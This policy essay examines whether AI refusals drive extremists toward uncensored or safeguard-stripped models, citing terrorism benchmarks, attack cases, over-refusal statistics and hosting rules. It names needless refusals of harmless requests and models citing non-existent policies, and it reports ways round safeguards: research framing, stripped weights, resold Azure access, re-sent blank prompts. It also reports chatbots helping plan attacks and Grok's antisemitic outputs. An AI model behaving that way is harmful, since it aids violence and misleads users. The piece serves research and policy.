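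A looser threshold would produce more false alarms because very few users are planning violence. Suppose 1,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users were planning violence, and an automatic filter caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag 900 plotters and about 90,000 innocent people, so only about 1% of its warnings would be correct. These numbers are invented, but any filter for something so rare will have this problem, and people have to review what it flags. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages.

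### How often do the models refuse?

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026) reports the results of a pilot benchmark, or standard test. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism that the organisation had listed. It put questions in English to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Some versions of a question stated a harmful purpose, some stated none, and some claimed that the user was a researcher. Each model got one chance to answer, with no follow-up.

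Tech Against Terrorism judged whether an answer gave uplift by running equivalent web searches and comparing the answer with what a competent person could have found in a similar time. About a third of the nearly 2,500 answers gave usable help beyond that. The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the content.

Across 27 models, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose changed from harm to research. Two of these were open-weight models whose safeguards had been removed by third parties, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model got the same questions, and these two complied equally often whatever the purpose, compliance among the other 25 would have risen from about 11% to 38%.

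A violent user who is open about their aims would therefore find a stripped model far more compliant. One who lies about them would gain less, because the ordinary models already comply with more than a third of that user's requests.

The choice of model matters more than whether its weights are public. Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, while two unaltered Mistral models ranked at the bottom with the stripped ones. A user who left Claude for an unaltered open model might therefore meet nearly as many refusals or far fewer, depending on the model. The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but a much smaller share on several other subjects.

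Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor, because a real user can ask again or build up to a request over a long conversation. That is fair as a point about how much help a persistent user could get, but a long conversation also gives a company more chances to notice the user, and the benchmark didn't test whether anyone would have closed the account. The benchmark also used English questions, so it didn't measure how the models behave in Arabic or Russian, where they might refuse less but also give worse answers.

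The one-third average also counts every model equally, however few people use it, so it doesn't show how much help violent people get in practice. With about 90 answers per model, small differences in the ranking could be due to chance. The person who asked may also lack the skills or means to act on a dangerous-looking answer.

Other tests confirm that popular assistants can fail badly. Researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks. Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that the ten chatbots they tried enabled violence three-quarters of the time on average and discouraged it in only 12% of cases. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported in November that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had got help planning such attacks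 from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

Refusals are therefore an unreliable barrier on mainstream services, so the public loses less protection when a violent user leaves than the companies' rules would suggest. But an attacker who got the same answers from ChatGPT would also have left a record with OpenAI. Running a model at home removes both the refusals and the company's record.

### What have attackers used?

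Tech Against Terrorism also tracks publicly known plots and attacks, by terrorists and others, in which AI gave practical help. By July 2026 its tracker contained more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The attackers might have killed as many people without AI.

The published totals don't separate mainstream assistants from altered models, so they can't show how many attackers had left services that refuse and keep watch. The best-documented cases involve mainstream services. They include Tumbler Ridge and the Windsor Castle crossbow case, in which the intruder talked to a Replika chatbot. French investigators also allege that a man used ChatGPT to research explosives for an attack in Paris. He denies planning one and says he was curious, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1625*. Israeli prosecutors charged a teenager over an attempted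 attack at a police station after he had consulted ChatGPT, according to the database's *Incident 1490* (2026).

Four cases are too few to rule out substantial use of altered models. If a quarter of all AI-assisted plots involved one, four randomly chosen plots would still include none about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The four also aren't a random sample. A company can search its records after an attack and disclose what it finds, as OpenAI did in Canada, but investigators may never learn that an attacker used a private model.

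*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports that the use of AI in plots and attacks rose sharply that year. Some rise was inevitable, since far more people in general were using chatbots by then. An attacker who asks ChatGPT a question today may just be asking what an attacker ten years ago would have searched for on Google.

The closest thing to a report of a terrorist consulting an uncensored model is a claim made in a pro-Islamic State chatroom in January 2026. A user posted what he said was a conversation about explosives with Uncensored AI, an Omaha service whose answers conservative influencers like to quote. He added that the paid version would give instructions for making explosives. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*, the group's researchers asked the free version for such instructions and didn't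 get them.

The researchers didn't try the paid version, so their test doesn't disprove the claim. But nobody has confirmed it, and the man may have exaggerated to impress the chatroom. He was also using a company's website rather than a private model, and he made the claim in a chatroom that researchers were watching. People who leave mainstream assistants can still give themselves away to informants, relatives or anyone else who hears them talk.

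### Do extremists adopt tools like this?

Some doubt that AI will change terrorism much, whichever model terrorists use. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, argue that attackers have historically preferred tools that are cheap, simple, reliable and easy to adapt. Politicians worried about terrorists using cyberweapons, for example, but attackers used knives and vehicles. Researchers still can't confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

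On this view, a chatbot saves terrorists time on propaganda, translation and research without giving them new abilities. Much of the information is already online, and a chatbot may get it wrong. Lack of knowledge is often not the main obstacle. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but never demonstrated a serious ability to use them.

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that terrorists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source tools and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke think AI makes the more likely kinds of terrorist activity only moderately worse, but they warn that small gains in efficiency can add up.

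Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts most of the sceptics' reasoning but uses it to argue against them. An altered model on a private computer is cheap, easy to use and adapt, and hard to detect, so it is close to the kind of tool the sceptics say terrorists like. His organisation adds that terrorist groups don't need to develop AI systems, because they can strip the safeguards from existing ones and run them offline.

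Some of the sceptics' own evidence supports this reply. Glazzard and colleagues suggest that some groups may have been slow to adopt AI because they fear surveillance, and note that terrorists' use of AI can give the police advance warning or evidence. A private model removes that deterrent, so low uptake of mainstream assistants doesn't necessarily mean that terrorists would have no interest in a model that nobody can monitor.

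Hadley's argument is weaker for the most capable models, because they are far too large to run on a home computer. Removing a model's refusals can also damage its other abilities. If a group rents computing power to run a large altered model, the company providing it could notice what the group is running. Hadley wants such companies to check customers who run altered models on a large scale.

The sceptics are probably right about most attackers today, who can get what they want from a familiar app. But Hadley is probably also right that private models will attract more people as home hardware improves, particularly those who fear surveillance. Even then, a better tool would increase the danger only from attackers who had lacked information or help with planning.

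### What cybercriminals have done

Cybercriminals are well ahead of extremists in using AI, according to *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026), so they offer a rough preview of what violent groups might do. They haven't settled on one kind of model. The 10a Labs census found that people who build hacking tools mostly start with an existing uncensored model. But in a case that came to light in February 2026, a small group of hackers with modest skills used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records.

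Some criminals steal access to mainstream models and resell it. A group called Storm-2139 used exposed login details to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, made tools to bypass its safeguards, and sold the access and the tools to other people. The buyers are still using a monitored service, but through somebody else's account. The provider can still spot the abuse and close the account, but it will have trouble telling the police who was typing.

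The security company CrowdStrike found 89% more attacks by people using AI in 2025 than in 2024. Some of these attackers would have attacked anyway and just changed their tools. Glazzard and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet significantly disrupted the cybercrime ecosystem, but the tools are improving so quickly that this judgement may already be out of date.

Cybercriminals also have better reasons to invest in AI than most terrorists do. A fraudster can recover the cost of a tool over thousands of victims and improve it after each failure. A lone attacker usually plans only one attack, so there is little reason to spend months setting up a model for it.

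Extremists may not have to do that work themselves, because criminals can do it for them. Neves describes people who belong to both hacking groups and violent online networks, and who use extremist channels to advertise AI tools for finding and harassing victims. The adverts are better evidence that these tools are being offered than that anyone is using them, and at least one was still in development. Neves also saw Islamic State supporters asking for advice on how to use "dark" language models. Sovereign citizens, who deny that the government has authority over them, were sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

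### Who would leave?

How much warning the police lose depends on which violent users leave. Those who leave because a service monitors its users have already thought about surveillance, so they would probably have told ChatGPT little that would alarm a reviewer. The man in Florida described his plans to ChatGPT in detail, and someone that careless is less likely to install a private model for secrecy.

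A community that gave its members a ready-made private assistant could weaken monitoring more than a few determined plotters who install their own, because careless members would use it too. Suppose 100 people are planning attacks, 80 of them careless and 20 careful, and monitoring would stop 10% of the careless ones and 1% of the careful ones, or about eight attacks in total. If only the careful people left the monitored services, monitoring would stop an average of 0.2 fewer attacks. If everyone left, all eight could go ahead.

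## How is being refused by a model unlike being banned from a platform?

A refusal gives people less reason to leave than a ban does, but it is easier to start using a second assistant than a second social network. The research on bans therefore probably overstates how many people will abandon mainstream assistants and understates how many will keep another model for questions ChatGPT won't answer.

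### Losing an answer

A banned speaker loses an audience. Infowars drew about 1.4 million views a day in the three weeks before the big platforms removed Alex Jones and about 715,000 in the three weeks after, according to a New York Times analysis cited by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Jones couldn't win those viewers back by rephrasing himself, whereas someone Claude refuses has lost one answer and can ask again.

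Many people ask again after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured the effect of refusals using logs of real conversations with 15 models. A model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse one person's request and answer an almost identical one from someone else. Comparing such cases helps separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the question. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, a refusal cut the chance of the user sending another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. It had no clear effect in the other six.

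People who ask risky questions tend to stop sooner whether or not the model refuses, so simply comparing what people did after refusals and after answers would have exaggerated the effect of refusal. With the model Koala, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the difference shrank to 3 points once Kireyev controlled for what they had asked.

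In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the messages people typed after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Others sent a blank message, which made the model try again and often write what it had just refused.

These results cover single conversations, mostly with older models, on sites that attract enthusiasts. Someone who ends a conversation may return an hour later, so even the 17-point effect is weak evidence of how many people leave a service. But persistence after a refusal is a reason to expect fewer departures than one would predict from the ban studies.

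### An assistant needs no other users

The biggest obstacle for an alternative social network is attracting enough members, because a network of ten people is dull however good its software is. An assistant works as well for one person as for a million, so people can switch to a new one without persuading their friends to come too.

People who use an AI assistant have one less reason than members of a platform to follow others who leave. When the heavy posters left r/The_Donald, Reddit became less interesting to the members they had talked to, but ChatGPT is no worse for anyone else if a thousand people stop using it. Alternative models are therefore more likely to gain users one at a time than in a mass migration, unless a leader recommends one to a large audience.

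People who want looser rules may also find them at another mainstream company. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people, recruited mainly from technology forums and professional networks. Censorship was the second most common frustration, at 15% of answers, behind made-up facts at 22%. Grok users rated its content policy their most important reason for choosing it, though only 26 of them answered.

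The general public seems less interested in looser rules. Daily American users of Grok's app fell by 28% after April 2026, according to *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from the app-tracking company Apptopia. Many things affect an app's popularity, but a large unmet demand for them should have helped Grok.

### Keeping both

After Reddit banned their forums, most of the members whom Monti and colleagues could match to Voat accounts kept using Reddit too. A ChatGPT user who meets an occasional refusal loses much less than these members did, so an even larger share of those who take up another model would probably keep using ChatGPT as well.

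Surveys differ on how many people use several assistants. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82% of active users had used at least two in the previous six months. Apptopia found that 86% of American users regularly used only one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, while 11% used two and 3% used more.

Different definitions explain much of the gap. Apptopia counted an app only if someone opened it at least five times in a month, and it didn't count websites or models on home computers. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the share of adults who "ever use" each of seven chatbots, from 44% for ChatGPT to 3% for Character.ai. The shares add up to 116%, but only about half of adults use chatbots at all (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), so the average user uses more than two of the seven.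 Most users have apparently tried several but rely on one.

People who download a second chatbot app don't necessarily use the first one less. Apptopia looked at four groups of people who had done this, and three of the groups then spent more time in their original app. The fourth group, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT.

For *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten people who already used several assistants to keep a diary for four days. All ten had a main model for everyday tasks and turned to others for checking, polishing or specialised jobs. An uncensored model could easily become one of these secondary models, used a few times a month for whatever the main one refuses.

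Using a fringe model alongside a mainstream assistant may do less harm than posting on both Reddit and a banned community's new site. Russo and colleagues found that people who posted on both sites became more toxic and more involved in similar subreddits, which exposed other Reddit users to the change. ChatGPT's users don't meet one another on ChatGPT, so someone who picks up a false belief from a second model can only spread it elsewhere.

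### Hosting and copies

A community's website can go offline when its service providers drop it, as happened to Parler and Kiwi Farms, but a model downloaded to a member's laptop keeps working whatever hosting companies decide. In this respect, the history of bans makes alternative models look more fragile than they are.

The advantage is smaller for a community that offers its assistant through a website or an app, which most ordinary followers would want. The service still needs a host and often a way to take payments. Hatreon, a crowdfunding site for people unwelcome on its mainstream rival Patreon, went down in 2017 when Visa stopped processing its payments, according to the Knight Institute. An assistant funded by subscriptions could fail in the same way, although its owner would still have the model.

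### Reach and capability

An alternative platform such as Gab lacks users and can't gain them just by waiting. A community's own assistant lacks ability instead, but it can improve whenever a large company publishes a better open-weight model, even if nobody in the community has done any research.

The capability gap hasn't closed steadily, though. Epoch AI puts it at about four months for 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. But even if the lag stays constant, leaving should get easier over time, particularly for people with simple needs. Once an open-weight model writes good enough cover letters, a user who mainly wants cover letters gives up little by using it, even if the best closed model can do harder things.

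### When is a second model worth having?

A simple calculation shows why adding an alternative model and switching to it are such different decisions. Suppose someone makes *n* requests a month and their mainstream assistant refuses a share *r* of them. An answer to a refused request is worth *v* to them. The alternative model answers everything but is weaker, so they lose *d* each time they use it for a request the mainstream assistant would have answered. The money and trouble it takes to use the alternative add up to *c* a month.

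Adding the alternative, and using it only for refused requests, pays when

*n·r·v* > *c*.

Switching to it for everything pays when

*n·r·v* > *n*(1 − *r*)·*d* + *c*.

The table shows three users' monthly gain or loss compared with doing nothing. The numbers are illustrative, with *n* = 100, *v* = 1 and *d* = 0.1.

| Share refused | Add, *c* = 5 | Switch fully, *c* = 5 | Add, *c* = 1 | Switch fully, *c* = 1 |
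|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3 | −12.8 | +1 | −8.8 |
| 10% | +5 | −4 | +9 | 0 |
| 40% | +35 | +29 | +39 | +33 |

At a cost of 5, the user who is refused 2% of the time neither adds a second model nor switches to it. The user refused 10% of the time adds the second model but would lose by switching. The user refused 40% of the time would gain even by switching fully, but adding is still better because it avoids using the weaker model for everything. Switching would be better only if dropping the mainstream assistant saved this user more than 6 a month, perhaps by ending a subscription.

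Most members of fringe communities are probably closer to the first user than the third, since chatbots rarely refused outright even in Dukić and colleagues' conversations about extremist ideas. Someone who asked almost entirely about attacks would be refused far more often, as Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark showed, and would have a stronger reason to switch than any user in the table.

When the cost falls from 5 to 1, the first user adds a second model too, although the mainstream assistant refuses no more than before. The refusal rate at which adding a model becomes worthwhile falls by four-fifths, from 5% to 1%, whereas the rate at which switching does falls by only about a quarter, from about 13.6% to 10%. A lower cost can therefore lead many people to add a second model while few leave mainstream assistants. A rise in the use of uncensored models does not prove that refusals have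 become stricter.

The real cost varies widely between people. In the Reddit discussions studied by Lee and colleagues, one member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online service. Another thought that a new Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself, compared with OpenAI's prices. People who already own a suitable machine have a much lower *c* than people who would have to buy one.

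Switching to an uncensored model after a refusal can also take almost no effort. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that sells access to GPT, Claude and Gemini models alongside uncensored ones, so customers can use both kinds with one account.

Unlike a cheaper alternative model, a better one, with a lower *d*, makes switching more attractive but hardly changes the case for adding, because someone who adds a model never uses it for ordinary requests. If *d* fell to zero while *c* stayed at 5, switching would become worthwhile at the same refusal rate as adding, 5%.

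### Resentment, loyalty and ideology

People can resent a refusal, which the calculation treats only as a missing answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a mix of correct answers, false answers and refusals. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining the refusals helped when they were rare but not when they were frequent.

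In that experiment, the AI said that it was unable to answer, not that a rule forbade it, so the result may not apply exactly to refusals based on rules. Still, it suggests that a weaker model that always answers could satisfy people more than its accuracy justifies. This would raise *v* in the calculation and possibly lower *d*.

Some people take refusals personally. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes users who wanted emotional support and experienced a chatbot's scripted refusal as rejection. A political extremist may feel something similar, but is more likely to blame the company.

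Shared anger of this kind followed bans too. *Weighing the Value and Risks of Deplatforming* (Greer, 2020) cites an analysis of Gab which found that the proportion of new members more than doubled in months when Twitter carried out mass bans. Newcomers often mentioned the bans and insulted the companies responsible. A refusal happens in private, so it is less likely to produce a wave of departures unless somebody posts a screenshot, as people did with the poem about Trump. A screenshot can also anger people who have never been refused, an effect the calculation can't capture because their *r* is zero.

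Loyalty makes switching harder. Some participants in the diary study stayed with a model because they felt it already knew them. One wildlife photographer said that Gemini knew he was "crazy about birds", while Claude would think he was "a weirdo". First experiences may matter too. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while people who had started with another tool rated it 2.82. Some of that gap must come from differences between the people who chose each tool, but an assistant that someone has used happily for two years is probably harder to give up than the calculation implies.

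Ideology can make a community's assistant attractive to people who never meet a refusal. Suppose that ChatGPT answers every question but contradicts the user's doctrine in a share *q* of its answers, and that the user values a friendlier answer at *w*. Adding the community's assistant then pays when

*n*(*r·v* + *q·w*) > *c*.

If there are no refusals, *q* = 10% and *w* = 0.6, then the left side is 6, which is enough to justify a cost of 5. A follower of Natural News who asks about vaccines every few days fits this case better than the original case.

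Identity also affects how much people use the substitute. After Reddit's bans, QAnon followers who left Reddit altogether averaged 11.3 messages a month on Voat, compared with 7.0 for those who kept using both. Among members of FatPeopleHate, the averages were much closer, at 8.3 and 7.3. Monti and colleagues attribute most of the growth of Voat's QAnon community to a few "zealots". A community's assistant might also get most of its use from a small group who choose it to express their beliefs.

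### Leaders and builders

Leaders can bring followers to an assistant much as they bring them to a new platform. Jones's audience could find him on Gab, and Mike Adams can recommend Enoch to people who already trust his advice on health. They may never compare it with other assistants on cost or refusal rate. A leader can also raise money that an ordinary business couldn't. The Knight Institute suggests that Rebekah Mercer, a conservative donor, may have invested in Parler partly for ideological reasons. A sponsor with similar motives could keep a movement's assistant running even if it had too few paying users to cover its costs.

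Both kinds of alternative depend on a few skilled people. Vu and colleagues conclude that cutting off a forum's suppliers is unlikely to be very effective unless somebody also stops its key maintainers. The supply of uncensored models is also concentrated, and 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found use a single family of them. If that family's creator stopped work, those applications could keep using the copies they already have, whereas Kiwi Farms might not survive long without Joshua Moon. But the copies would fall further behind with each new generation of models, so a community that wanted to keep up would still need somebody to prepare newer uncensored models.

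## Would fewer refusals, or limits on altered models, weaken the push?

Removing needless refusals would probably weaken the push a little, with little downside, but it wouldn't win over people who object to what mainstream assistants say. Limits on altered models would make it harder to leave mainstream assistants, mainly for people without technical skills, and some of those models would move elsewhere.

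Each measure would change a different term in the earlier calculation, in which someone gains by adding a second model when *n*(*r·v* + *q·w*) > *c*. Refusing less lowers *r*, the share of requests that the mainstream assistant turns down. A useful partial answer lowers *v*, because the user is missing less. Limits on the supply of altered models raise *c*, the cost of using the second model.

Suppose someone makes 100 requests a month and is refused 10% of the time, with *v* = 1 and *c* = 5. A second model is worth 10 to them, which is more than *c*, so they add one. If refusals fell to 2%, it would be worth only 2, and they wouldn't add it. But fewer refusals wouldn't reduce the incentive for a Natural News follower who is never refused and adds a second model because they dislike what ChatGPT says.

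### How often do assistants refuse harmless requests?

On some tests, needless refusals have almost disappeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports how often the model refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects in seven languages. The model refused none of them when it ran without extra instructions, and 0.34% on claude.ai, the public chatbot, where Anthropic's standing instructions accompany every conversation.

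Models refuse far more harmless prompts on harder tests. Jordan put thousands of prompts to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (August 2026). The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of harmless prompts on an older test and 15.2% to 45.2% on a newer, harder one. Both tests consist of safe questions that look unsafe, and whoever writes them decides how unsafe they look, so neither range shows how often ordinary users meet a refusal.

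Refusals are much more common in some technical fields than on average. Anthropic's figures leave out the separate filters that block biology and cybersecurity requests in the finished product, and Anthropic admits that these filters still block some harmless requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions when it tested the previous model, Fable 5. Such refusals give a security tester a good reason to keep an open-weight model, but they hardly affect a conspiracy forum.

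Political refusals are closer to what fringe communities complain about. In March 2026 the Oversight Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of the requests about countries that tolerate such criticism and 34% of those about countries that punish it. Grok 4 Fast refused none. The Board tested the underlying models, so the rates in finished chatbots may differ.

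Models sometimes refused the Board's requests to criticise a head of state, with the explanation that they never criticise any, and then criticised one from another country. Refusals like these are probably the best ones to remove first. People can use screenshots of them to argue that the companies are biased, and fulfilling a request for something like a protest flyer doesn't give anyone dangerous help.

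Other refusals are harder to give up. Without extra instructions, Fable 5.1 gave unacceptable answers to 5.3% of harmful requests. The instructions on claude.ai cut that to about 0.5%, while needless refusals rose from zero to 0.34%. Suppose 1,000 people ask about sensitive subjects and ten of them mean harm. At these rates, the instructions would cause about seven needless refusals for each harmful answer they prevented. Seven is acceptable if the answer would have helped someone make a bomb, but too many if it would have been an offensive joke.

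However, developers can sometimes reduce needless refusals without helping more people do harm. On claude.ai, for example, Fable 5.1 did better than the earlier Opus 5 on both measures.

### Political slant

Developers have also been trying to make their models more even-handed, partly because of political pressure. A July 2025 executive order aimed to keep "woke" AI out of the US government, as Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) recounts. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) now counts refusing a political question without a valid reason as a form of bias. OpenAI tested its models on roughly 500 questions covering 100 topics, written from five political viewpoints, and had a model grade the answers. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

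OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed any political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training Claude to engage with opposing views in equal depth. In Anthropic's own test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

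An outside test by the Washington Post, reported in Schaul (2026), *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, was less favorable to OpenAI. It used questions that academic researchers had designed. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Even Grok leaned left on average. The Post looked at which side's arguments appeared, whereas OpenAI graded answers against its own rules for objectivity, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

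Neither test necessarily shows what a long-time user sees, because ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations and adapt to them. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) describes an audit designed to address this. Just before the midterm elections, 160 Americans asked the same questions in their own accounts, with the memory feature on and off.

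Reducing political slant may be easy. Andrew Hall, a political economist at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the instructions made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. More neutral answers could keep some ordinary conservatives from looking elsewhere, but they wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to hear that vaccines cause autism, because a politically neutral assistant would still say that they don't.

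### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a rough test of whether a less restricted mainstream assistant would take customers from a fringe one. On 8 July 2025, days after its developer released a version intended to be less "politically correct", Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The developer soon apologised.

Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, called Grok's antisemitic statements "glorious" and "true", then used the episode to promote Gab's chatbot. This comes from an analysis in The Jerusalem Post by the Antisemitism Research Center, part of an advocacy group. Antisemitic influencers also recommended Gab's chatbot as an "uncensored" alternative, and Torba claimed it was growing more popular.

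Grok's behaviour therefore didn't take away Gab's sales pitch. Torba called the episode the "brief liberation of Grok", implying that a big company would always restrict its model again and that Gab wouldn't.

This single case is weak evidence. Grok behaved this way only briefly, so we don't know whether Gab would have lost customers if it had continued. Torba had a product to sell and would probably have promoted it whatever Grok did, and he gave no figures for his claim about popularity. Grok also volunteered antisemitic claims, which goes beyond refusing less. A fairer test would be a mainstream model that writes what people ask for without adding such views. Grok 4 Fast came closer in March 2026, when it refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for political criticism, but Gab had still launched its own AI app a month earlier.

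The danger of imitating Gab to compete with it is clearer than the benefit. Grok, on X, had a much larger audience than Gab's Arya, so its antisemitic answers could reach far more people.

### Answering without endorsing

An assistant can refuse to write a dangerous or hateful text and still respond to the person who asked for it. Dukić and colleagues want AI companies to do more than refuse, end the conversation or block the account. They propose that assistants calm a worrying conversation and point the user towards help before a threat is imminent. Companies would also need a way to pass difficult cases to staff, and clear rules for reporting the most serious ones.

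Suppose a man asks an assistant for a leaflet blaming migrants for the loss of his job. A bare refusal gives him no reason to reconsider. Under this proposal, the assistant might decline to write the leaflet but take his unemployment seriously, explain what is wrong with the claim about migrants, and suggest where he could get advice. If he started talking about hurting someone, a staff member would look at the conversation.

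The aim is to make him less likely to look for a substitute and to keep him talking to an assistant that disagrees with him. Experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that such conversations can change people's minds. Claude was the only model that consistently de-escalated in tests by Dukić and colleagues, so the approach is feasible but far from standard. The models also tended to keep the style they started with, which makes the first answer especially important. But those tests can't show whether a real person would have calmed down or stayed.

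Refusals have become less abrupt. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, an older model, and 72% used identical wording to apologize and say it couldn't help. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. This may reduce resentment, though Nahar and colleagues found that explanations helped only when refusals were rare. The reasons also need to be true, but the Oversight Board found models citing policies that apparently didn't exist.

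The evidence from social media that milder moderation provokes less backlash is thin. *Synergies between “Hard” and “Soft” Interventions Against Online Extremism* simulated an anti-immigration Facebook group whose members updated their beliefs as extremists posted. Removing the extremists worked better when combined with "inoculation", which exposes people to weakened versions of extremist arguments so that they learn to resist them. But this result comes only from a simulation, and the study didn't measure backlash.

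Real cases give little more support. Reddit restricted r/The_Donald in February 2020 without closing it, and its members still set up their own site. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of temporary and permanent bans on public attention, but they did not measure anger.

Longer answers also have risks. Dukić and colleagues found many answers that combined a correction with sympathy for the harmful idea, and a user can easily remember only the sympathy. Someone who wanted a leaflet may find unrequested counselling more irritating than a refusal. Referral to staff means that somebody reads private conversations, which is one reason people give for running their own models.

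### Hosting rules

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, could make altered models harder to find. Its rules direct uploaders to minimise the risk that their content could generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material", according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which tracks the rules. They also prohibit models designed to break into computer systems or write malicious code.

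Enforcement is uneven. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November that the site had more than 6,500 models in July that were labelled as having no safeguards. In early October, Hugging Face removed one advertised for offensive cyberattacks. It left similar models up, including others by the same creator, and didn't answer questions about the difference.

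The rule is also hard to apply, because removing a model's refusals doesn't show what the model is for. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, explain that an AI system can both "contain" content and be an open-ended tool. A moderator can't judge a model by reading it, as they could a racist leaflet. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* similarly says that models need more thorough analysis than static content.

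One answer is to judge a model by its context. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* says the code-sharing site considers how a project's makers set it up, market it and support users. This approach would catch a chatbot that its maker advertises to neo-Nazis, but would miss the same chatbot if its description were bland.

Hugging Face's record on sexual deepfakes suggests that public complaints aren't enough. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (July 2025) found that models journalists had exposed were still available more than a week later. Automatic testing might work better. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested nine leading image models on the site and found that seven would undress a person in a picture on request. AI Forensics then built a prototype that automatically found apps that could do this.

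A host could similarly test text models by asking them a set of dangerous questions. It could start with models from the few accounts that produce the most downloaded altered models. But the test would show only whether a model complies, and someone would still have to decide whether that alone is enough reason to remove it.

Models that one site removes can reappear on another. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models that generate images of real people, after pressure from payment companies. Its users organised to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had announced the ban in advance, which gave users time to copy the models. The copying that 10a Labs documented would make uncensored text models just as hard to get rid of.

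Removal could still deter people who would download a model from a familiar site but wouldn't search for a copy. It would have less effect on assistants that fringe communities have built themselves. Natural News offers Enoch on its own website, and rules against terrorism, child abuse and hacking don't cover bad medical advice.

### Companies that run chatbots for others

Few followers will install a model themselves, so rules for the companies that provide chatbots through websites and apps could affect how many people use a community's assistant. Dukić and colleagues want clearer legal liability for a model's developer, the company that offers it as a chatbot and any company that distributes it. They also want the UK government to bring standalone chatbots fully within its online safety rules, which in many cases don't yet cover them.

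A narrow duty might require a chatbot service to assess the risk of violence, keep records and report credible threats. This would preserve some of the warning that police lose when someone runs a model at home. The duty would barely affect Arya, which mostly argues against violence.

A broader duty could cover antisemitic or anti-vaccine answers, but governments would then have to decide which opinions a chatbot may express. Most such opinions are legal in the United States, and Torba would have a much stronger case that the authorities were censoring him. The Antisemitism Research Center prefers that mainstream platforms ban Gab's chatbot. That would avoid a law but leave the decision to companies such as Apple and Google.

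Strict rules could also push some users of hosted chatbots to run models on their own computers. This may not matter much for anti-vaccine followers, since few would make the effort, but it could mean that nobody sees the conversations of someone planning an attack.

### Testing models before release

Nobody can recall published weights, so the best time to test a model for dangerous abilities is before publication. The International AI Safety Report recommends that developers do this, according to Michigan Public. The tests should include a version of the model without safeguards, because somebody else will soon make one.

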